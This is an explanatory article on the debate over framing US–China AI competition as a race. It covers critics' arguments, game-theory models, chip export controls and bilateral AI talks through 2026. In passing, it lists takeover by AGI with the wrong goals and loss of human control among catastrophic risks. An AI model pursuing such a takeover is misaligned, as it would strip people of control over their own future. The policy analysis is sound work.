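# AI-safety critics of the US–China AI race framing

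## The warning, the people who give it, and their reasoning

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and since about 2017 American officials and company heads have described their rivalry as a race that one country will win and the other lose. Some critics of this framing worry mainly about AI itself. They work in AI governance, the study of how states and companies should control the technology, or belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They warn that a country that believes it is in a race will accept dangers it would otherwise refuse, and will find it harder to agree on anything with its rival. The dangers they mean are mass death or permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems, their misuse, or a war over them.

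In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, May 2026), Yi-Ling Liu traces America's fear of losing the race back to a 2017 plan in which China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. American companies soon used this fear to their advantage. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In October 2022 the Biden administration greatly widened export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and talk in Washington turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many officials came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all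 rivals. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but applied it to a different contest. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring a race for global dominance. But several of the president's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and to them winning meant that the world would run on American chips and software. Most of the arguments below concern the race to AGI rather than this competition for market share.

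### Three claims that travel together

Critics of the framing often combine three claims, though a person can hold any one of them without the others. The historical claim is that the race to AGI is largely an American story and that China is not racing. The strategic claim is that a race to superintelligence would defeat the purposes of whoever ran it. (Superintelligence here has its older meaning of AI far more capable than any person. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.) The policy claim is that export controls on chips damage cooperation between the US and Chinese governments.

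Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, is the writer most closely tied to the historical claim. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that either race talk or an actual race could encourage corner-cutting on safety or raise the risk of conflict, but accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitions. He went much further in a later paper, *The most dangerous fiction*, concluding that the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion with approval. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will one day let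 a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

Liu's article draws on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer. According to the article's disclosure, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the publication's main funder and also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The same foundation paid for work at RAND and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that Liu credits with shaping Biden's containment policy, so its funding does not clearly favour one side. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a narrower point in November 2024. He objected that the commission had called for the US to race without offering evidence that China was racing, though he did not claim that China was staying out of a race.

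The strategic claim comes mainly from theorists. Katzke and Futerman argue it at length in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the October 2026 "triple risk" paper with Rendall, so the three papers are not three independent judgements. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, reached a similar conclusion in an October 2024 essay against the "entente", a plan for democracies to build powerful AI first. He argued that the race has no human winner because nobody knows how to control such systems.

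The claim about export controls has the least support in this group. Liu blames the narrative for the mistrust between the two countries and does not single out the controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, report that some American experts think the controls have made work with China on AI governance harder, but they don't elaborate. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race*, which comes from outside the AI-safety world, describes a cycle of US controls and Chinese retaliation that could extend to the Taiwan Strait. That point is more about conflict than about safety talks. Katzke and Futerman take no position on chips. They think the US can pursue a general technological lead, but they oppose a race to superintelligence. Many people who fear the race support the controls.

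Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing when its AI policy aims above all to reach AGI before others do. They treat hampering rivals as one of the priorities that follow from that aim. Whether a chip control counts as racing therefore depends on its purpose, since the same control could serve that aim or a more modest one.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Much of the evidence for the historical claim is what China has not done. Its AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. Beijing also has not moved to centralise compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, though Liu regards this as necessary for any serious state-led attempt. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that openly want AGI, had raised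 around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries and developers still publish many leading models for anyone to download, both of which states in a real race would probably stop.

Other evidence points the opposite way. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach, but it does put AGI in the national plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all voiced AGI ambitions, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues, who side with Ó hÉigeartaigh, nonetheless cite an NBC News report of October 2025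 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. They also limit their judgement to how China talks and behaves in public, since a secret programme would not appear in a published plan.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever-larger models makes little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, China's apparent restraint is partly due to scarcity rather than a different philosophy, and it could change once the labs get more chips. Up to 2026 the Chinese state had not visibly organised itself to reach AGI first, but several Chinese companies wanted to get there, so the claim that "China is not racing" is too strong.

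### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two premises that advocates of racing need, and show what follows from them. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

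The most direct danger is war. If an American project could cancel China's ability to retaliate, China would have reason to see the project as a threat to its existence and to strike before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and find that each undermines the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing either. The US might hide the project, but its power use, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety. China might also try to steal the work, but success would erase the American lead, and preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

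Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe ways nuclear deterrence could fail even if no one plans a preventive war. Autonomous weapons could cause havoc without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or could knock out command systems. AI-based intelligence could find submarines and missiles, or a rival might believe that it can. Faster military decisions leave the two sides less time to talk. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might enter a war thinking it was ahead.

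A country that avoids war still has to keep control of what it builds. The racers assume that the winning system could overwhelm the world's militaries, which would also make it the worst system to lose control of. To outrun every rival, it would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous behaviour, and finding such behaviour is of little use if the developer is under too much pressure to stop.

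If control succeeds, the few people who direct the system hold the same overwhelming advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman count this concentration of power as the third danger, after war and loss of control, because an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: misuse of well-behaved AGI, takeover by AGI with the wrong goals, preventive war, smaller disruptions that accumulate and end in collapse, and people gradually and voluntarily handing power to machines. Technical work on AI goals directly addresses only the takeover risk. Rendall and colleagues identify three risks: war, loss of control, and the possibility that the US might start a race and be overtaken, which enthusiasts tend to skip.

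Winning the race may also bring less of an advantage than its proponents claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a one-step lead would give anyone dominance. They suggest it might take a fifteen-step lead, which theft and sabotage would make hard to keep. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, arguing that AI competition has no finish line because knowledge leaks and rivals copy it.

These papers then describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, rather than the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's version, each side scores 10 if neither races and 1 if both race, while a lone racer scores 2 and its rival 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same structure in stages, but their conclusion depends on the last stage more than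 they acknowledge. After they account for the dangers and lower the value of winning, a lone racer scores 3, the same as under mutual restraint, and a side facing a racer still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. At that point, racing is never worse than restraint and sometimes better. Restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, and they leave open how likely that cooperation is.

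In this theory, a government's decision to build superintelligence therefore depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do, which is why the dispute over China's intentions matters so much. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a US government that cares only about national survival and sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It would build one if it thought there was a 20% chance that China would otherwise do so first, but not if it put that chance at 5%.

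### The case for winning

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known arguments for an American-led victory. Both took AI risk seriously. Aschenbrenner feared that the Chinese Communist Party could use superintelligence to make totalitarian rule permanent. He argued that a healthy lead would give the US spare time, part of which it could "cash in" for safety work at the most dangerous moment. Once victory was certain, the US would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Amodei proposed an entente, a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, limit its rivals' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined its side. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand permanently.

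Rendall and colleagues call the fear of permanent totalitarianism reasonable, but they doubt the plan to prevent it by winning the race. The plan assumes that China will not intervene while it is losing, and will then either accept terms or fall without too much harm. It also assumes that the winner will want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman's argument about the close race implies that China would refrain from attacking only if America had no lead to use.

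None of this resolves the hardest case, in which a rival is certain to race whatever the US does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do then. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that American restraint makes a Chinese race less likely. The first claim seems safe, but the second is a prediction about Beijing that cannot be derived from game theory.

### A worked example

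A calculation with invented numbers shows how hostility and suspicion can each produce a race. It is loosely based on *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Two sides compete to build powerful AI, and each can be careful or hasty. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a hasty winner has a 30% chance. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a hasty side beats a careful one 80% of the time. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a side does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

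When *e* is 0.8, a hasty side facing a careful rival wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rival wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, an outcome worth 0.2 to the hasty side, which adds 0.036. The hasty side's expected value is 0.56 + 0.036 = 0.596. The other values follow in the same way.

| Enmity | Own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
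| 0.8 | Careful | 0.54 | 0.292 |
| 0.8 | Hasty | 0.596 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | Careful | 0.765 | 0.572 |
| 0.3 | Hasty | 0.686 | 0.595 |

At high enmity, haste is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides are therefore hasty, and each ends with 0.42 when it could have had 0.54 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival would not help. At low enmity, each side does best by matching its rival's care or haste, so a false belief that the rival is racing can start a race that neither wanted. With these figures, haste becomes the better choice only when a side thinks its rival is more than about 77% likely to be hasty.

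The results depend on the chosen numbers. With these, the trust dilemma exists only when enmity (*e*) is between roughly 0.19 and 0.59. Below that range, being careful is always the better choice, and above it, rushing always is. Aschenbrenner and Amodei can be read as saying that *e* is high because the rival's victory might mean lasting tyranny. The critics can be read as saying that race rhetoric increases both *e* and suspicion.

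The example also leaves out the option Katzke and Futerman are hoping for, which is that neither side builds superintelligence. With that option available, even bitter enemies could prefer restraint, provided each could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think checking is feasible because the data centres are too big to hide, but they concede that it would become harder if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such large centres unnecessary.

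## Chip export controls: the dispute among people worried about AI risk

People who think a race to superintelligence would be dangerous disagree about whether the United States should keep advanced chips from China. Supporters of the controls say they slow China and so leave more time to make AI safe, while critics say they give Beijing a reason to distrust whatever Washington offers later.

### From the 2022 controls to the rule on rented chips

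On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed the controls by requiring export licences that it intended to grant only rarely. The rules defined the restricted chips by their technical performance, and some restrictions also depended on the buyer and the intended use. To make the controls work, the United States needed help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which hold other parts of the supply chain.

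Several people with a background in AI risk had already worked on chip policy. Jason Matheny, once a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. He joined the Biden White House in 2021, then left three months before the controls came out to run RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the National Security Council and later to Anthropic. These careers put people worried about AI risk close to the officials who made the policy, but do not show that AI risk was the motive. The government's stated concern was China's military.

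Effective altruists disagree about whether their community was trying to beat China or reduce tensions. Some remember the early CSET as a moderating influence. Its researchers showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, partly because they thought false fears would feed an arms race. Others reply that the chip export controls were plainly hawkish, and that the writing about them was mainly motivated by a desire to stay ahead of China in AI capabilities. Defenders answer that holding China back does not require the US to speed up, so a person can support controls and oppose a race. Some of the same people did both kinds of work, so neither description fits the whole community. At least one critic came to expect harm from the movement's future AI policy work after seeing members celebrate the controls as a success.

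The Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo describes how a measure aimed at a few critical technologies gradually spread across large parts of the chip and computing industry. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the administration issued the "diffusion rule", which capped chip exports to many countries besides China. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, it would also have extended controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

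The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) responded by complaining that the government was losing the AI race in the name of winning it, and that if winning was the priority, it should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called this pair of claims bizarre and said the mistake behind it was surprisingly common among AI safety advocates. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger has little to gain from advising the government on how to run it better.

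US policy on chip sales to China then changed direction more than once. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with Biden's limits, but in 2025 Trump's Commerce Department blocked its sale there. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally persuaded the president to lift the ban by arguing that the US is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government.

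On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved the other way by tightening controls on rented computing power. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, to train its models. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will reach unauthorised buyers. It took effect at once, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as an interim final rule, which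 the department can still revise.

Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes how Washington could either trade the controls away in deals with Beijing or enforce them robustly. Rhodium's analysts think a path between the two is more likely.

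### How controls could damage cooperation

Refusing to sell chips is an unfriendly act, and critics think the harm goes beyond causing offense. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the competition, which includes the controls, has impeded work on an international framework for safe AI. One effective altruist argues that chips are more like oil or steel than fighter jets, because armies need them but so does everyone else, and that states normally withhold such goods only from outcasts. On this view, a country that can be treated as an outcast without having attacked anyone has less to lose by attacking someone. A supporter of the controls replies that countries routinely withhold technology with military uses, such as satellite and rocket parts, from their rivals. Both comparisons are partly right, since the same chip can run a shopping assistant or train a model for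 cyberattacks.

Trade also gives both sides something to lose. Another effective altruist argues that controls push the two economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose from an arms race and more to gain from winning it. Huang also relied on economic dependence in his argument for selling to China, but he valued it as an American advantage. Dependence on American chips gives Beijing a reason to avoid a break in relations only while it trusts the US to keep selling them. After 2022 it had little reason for that trust, and a new offer of chips probably could not restore its earlier restraint.

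The controls may also push China to develop the technology it cannot buy. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that the controls speed up Chinese innovation and complicate cooperation. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, thinks that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to pursue AI by deepening the dependence that drives that pursuit. However, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance is older than the chip controls. That weakens the claim that the controls created the policy, but they could still have made it more urgent and persuaded Chinese companies to follow it.

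In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, in a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, software agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft applies when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but exempts customers who use a Chinese model remotely. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came as the US and China were making progress in their talks on AI safety, so restrictions on both sides had not stopped the talks.

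### Should anyone call the controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian, who writes about Chinese AI, makes a different complaint in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. She argues that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who treat them as such make it harder to work with Chinese people on safety. Her evidence includes encounters with American researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed the Chinese nationals would approve of it. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research.

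An American who works on export controls answered Qian in *Export Controls Are AI Safety*. The critic agrees that nobody should expect such help and attributes the expectation to faulty reasoning. The researchers think that everyone wants to avoid extinction and that risk falls when fewer people have powerful AI, so everyone should support controls that reduce the number. This reasoning ignores who gets to keep the chips, and Americans tend to assume that it should be the US and its friends. Qian quotes the saying "your butt decides your head". The critic accepts it, but holds that a policy can reduce the risk of extinction and still create winners and losers.

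They also differ over what "safety" covers. Qian's critic admits that supporters of the controls include China hawks and protectionists, so the whole policy can easily look like national security under another name. But the critic would also widen "AI safety" to include human rights abuses, and hopes the controls will hinder surveillance and the protection of authoritarian governments. This rather strengthens Qian's case, because a Chinese official has good reason to be wary of the word "safety" if it includes weakening the Chinese government's hold on its people.

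Her critic partly accepts that controls make China less willing to listen, but thinks different institutions can handle controls and engagement. RAND and the US government can work on controls while METR, which evaluates AI models, or Concordia AI talks to Chinese developers. Some of that engagement succeeded while controls were in force. The critic also finds it condescending to assume that Chinese companies will take no safety measures without Western help.

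An essay Amodei published in September 2026 tested this division of labour. It called for the industry to slow down and for Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the US was pursuing technological hegemony, treating one executive's post almost as White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the eventual need for cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Qian's argument would predict this reaction, because the essay combined a proposal to slow down with a plan to contain China, and Chinese officials responded to the containment plan.

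Not all Chinese readers react this way. In January 2026 the influential WeChat account AI Era earnestly summarized another of Amodei's essays and called him "gentle and elegant", even though the essay described the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) cites this as an example of how warmly Chinese technology media receive Western writing on safety. Amodei's support for controls had not discredited him with that audience. The damage Qian describes may mostly affect dealings with officials, who would have to negotiate any agreement.

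Her critic prefers containment combined with engagement to containment alone, and ranks engagement alone last. The model is nuclear policy, in which states try to stop the spread of weapons while helping each other with reactor safety and waste. This comparison leaves out consent, since most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty agreeing not to acquire them in return for promised civilian technology, whereas China never agreed to the chip controls.

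The critic's largest concession is that stopping China from developing frontier models, the most capable ones, hampers engagement for no clear safety benefit, because current models seem well below the threshold for danger. The critic would instead ban all chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The premise that current models aren't dangerous now looks weaker. In June 2026 Amodei described the discovery, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks to banks and critical infrastructure. Washington's November 2026 rule also goes against the proposal by tightening the rented access that the critic wanted to open.

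### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters mainly argue that a lead over China gives the US more time. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In early 2025 Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, asked Amodei how he reconciled his support for controls with the safety community's warnings about racing. Amodei said the two "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the US and China being equally matched. Katzke and Futerman's worry about a close race supports the same conclusion. But like Aschenbrenner's plan, the argument works only if whoever holds the lead uses some of it to proceed more cautiously.

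Another defence of the controls is that they give the United States leverage. One person who works on export-control policy argues that China will accept a mutual pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, and that countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before signing one. This person adds that China has already taken offence at the controls, so lifting them now would give up the advantage without restoring trust. An effective altruist who opposes the controls replies that the United States is already powerful enough to have plenty of leverage, while trust is scarce. This critic thinks Washington should have proposed a joint framework first and imposed controls only if China refused.

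Export controls give the US leverage only if it offers to ease them in return for something, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed its controls to obtain a pause. Trump's condition for allowing H200 sales was a share of the revenue. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because of smuggling and other factors. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China commission that cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download, also reduce the leverage the US would otherwise have as the world's supplier.

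Controlling computing power might also help verify an agreement. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can find copied software. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies confirm that AI chips remain in authorised places, and the November 2026 rule already makes some data centres name their users. An inspector checking a pause would want both kinds of information. But these measures help the US government monitor China without giving the Chinese government any information about American laboratories, which a treaty would also have to cover. They also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips, because American sellers have no record of those chips. If export controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking, they gradually reduce this benefit.

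### Amodei's position in late 2026

Amodei now wants both to slow AI down and to keep chips from China. In January 2026, when the US was moving to allow H200 sales to China, he told Bloomberg that the sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among democracies to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He presented this as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead.

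The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explicitly ties the slowdown to the controls, which for Amodei help make slowing down feasible. It restates the international part of the plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that he backs three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act, and answers the worry about China by saying that the US has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

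Anthropic has begun to use a little of that lead by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls since, as Xiao pointed out in September, it competes with Chinese open-source models. This gives Chinese readers another reason to doubt Anthropic's motive, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong.

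### What the controls have done so far

China remains far behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. David Feith of the Hudson Institute compares American output of roughly 6.89 million chips in 2026 with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, both in Nvidia B300 equivalents, which would put Huawei's output at about 1 to 2% of the American figure. Feith adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint.

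Chinese companies are also learning to manage with local hardware. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users is easier than training a new frontier model, so this is evidence of only partial independence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies ordered few H200s even after Washington allowed the sales. Beijing may have discouraged purchases to protect its own chipmakers, or buyers may have feared that Washington would reverse itself again. Either explanation suggests that lifting a control does not simply restore the earlier trade.

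These figures measure hardware, and the controls explain only part of the gap, because China trailed in chipmaking before 2022. The figures are even weaker evidence about cooperation, and the two sides draw opposite predictions from the same 7%. If supporters are right about leverage, China should be readier to make a deal when it has so little computing power. The effective altruist who opposes the controls expects a wide gap to make agreement harder, because China will not agree to permanent second place and the US would have to give up a larger lead to accept equal limits. On this account, the US and the Soviet Union may have agreed on nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up.

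## Government talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments should start talking about the risks of advanced AI, even though Washington had tightened its thirteen-month-old chip controls four weeks earlier. Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the Biden administration never held a second.

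In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the Geneva meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. As a result, the discussion drifted from AI risks into politics and trade. In their public accounts, China said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI sector, and the United States mentioned concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government announced an agreement.

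The Geneva talks give the critics some direct evidence, because a meeting about AI safety became partly about chip controls. But Beijing had another grievance, since Washington announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors the same day. Beijing also chose its own delegation, and it might have sent diplomats to a first meeting on military AI with a rival even if trade relations had been good.

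### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary repeated the commitment, so both governments had publicly endorsed it. The American text also says the two leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to rule anything out.

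The nuclear sentence is clearer, but it does not define "control". It could mean that a person must authorise every launch, or only that a person sets the rules in advance and can intervene. The two governments also provided no way to check compliance. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they can't show what software runs inside a command centre, and neither military is likely to let the other inspect it.

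The sentence also covers only the final decision, so AI could still process radar and satellite data, judge whether an attack is under way, and recommend a response. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further. It promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima text does not cover the steps that inform the decision.

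Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. A president who has ten minutes to decide and has been told the system is 99% accurate might not realise how likely an alarm is to be false. A human would still control the decision, as the statement requires, but could start a nuclear war by mistake.

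Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an important first step towards addressing a long-term strategic risk, as MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports. MacCarthy and Schonander think each side already favored the restraint for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. The 2022 review supports this reading on the American side. China, however, had never made such a statement before, so Sullivan got something new from Beijing. Both accounts can be true, but if MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the Lima statement is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to a restraint that required either of them to give something up.

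Xi used the same meeting to attack the controls, saying that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's description of its own policy. The two governments agreed on the nuclear statement despite this dispute, but the statement did not ease it. Sullivan said that Biden's team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep the controls, and in early December the United States tightened them again.

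### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

More than two years passed between Geneva and the next official session on AI, during which the United States changed presidents and fought a trade war with China. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

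After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. In June, the US government briefly extended its controls from chips to models. It ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. It later lifted the order for Fable but kept the stronger Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. Preparations for the dialogue continued.

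The first session took place on 20 September in New York, as part of a round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists the participants as Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had advised both governments to send technical experts with their senior officials and to keep export controls out of the discussion. Export controls are harder to keep out when trade officials also lead the AI talks. But those officials were already meeting regularly, which may be why the session happened.

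Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests. The summit did not produce looser controls, but it led to two agreements on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and set the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

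Both names refer to the same dialogue about AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use its term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

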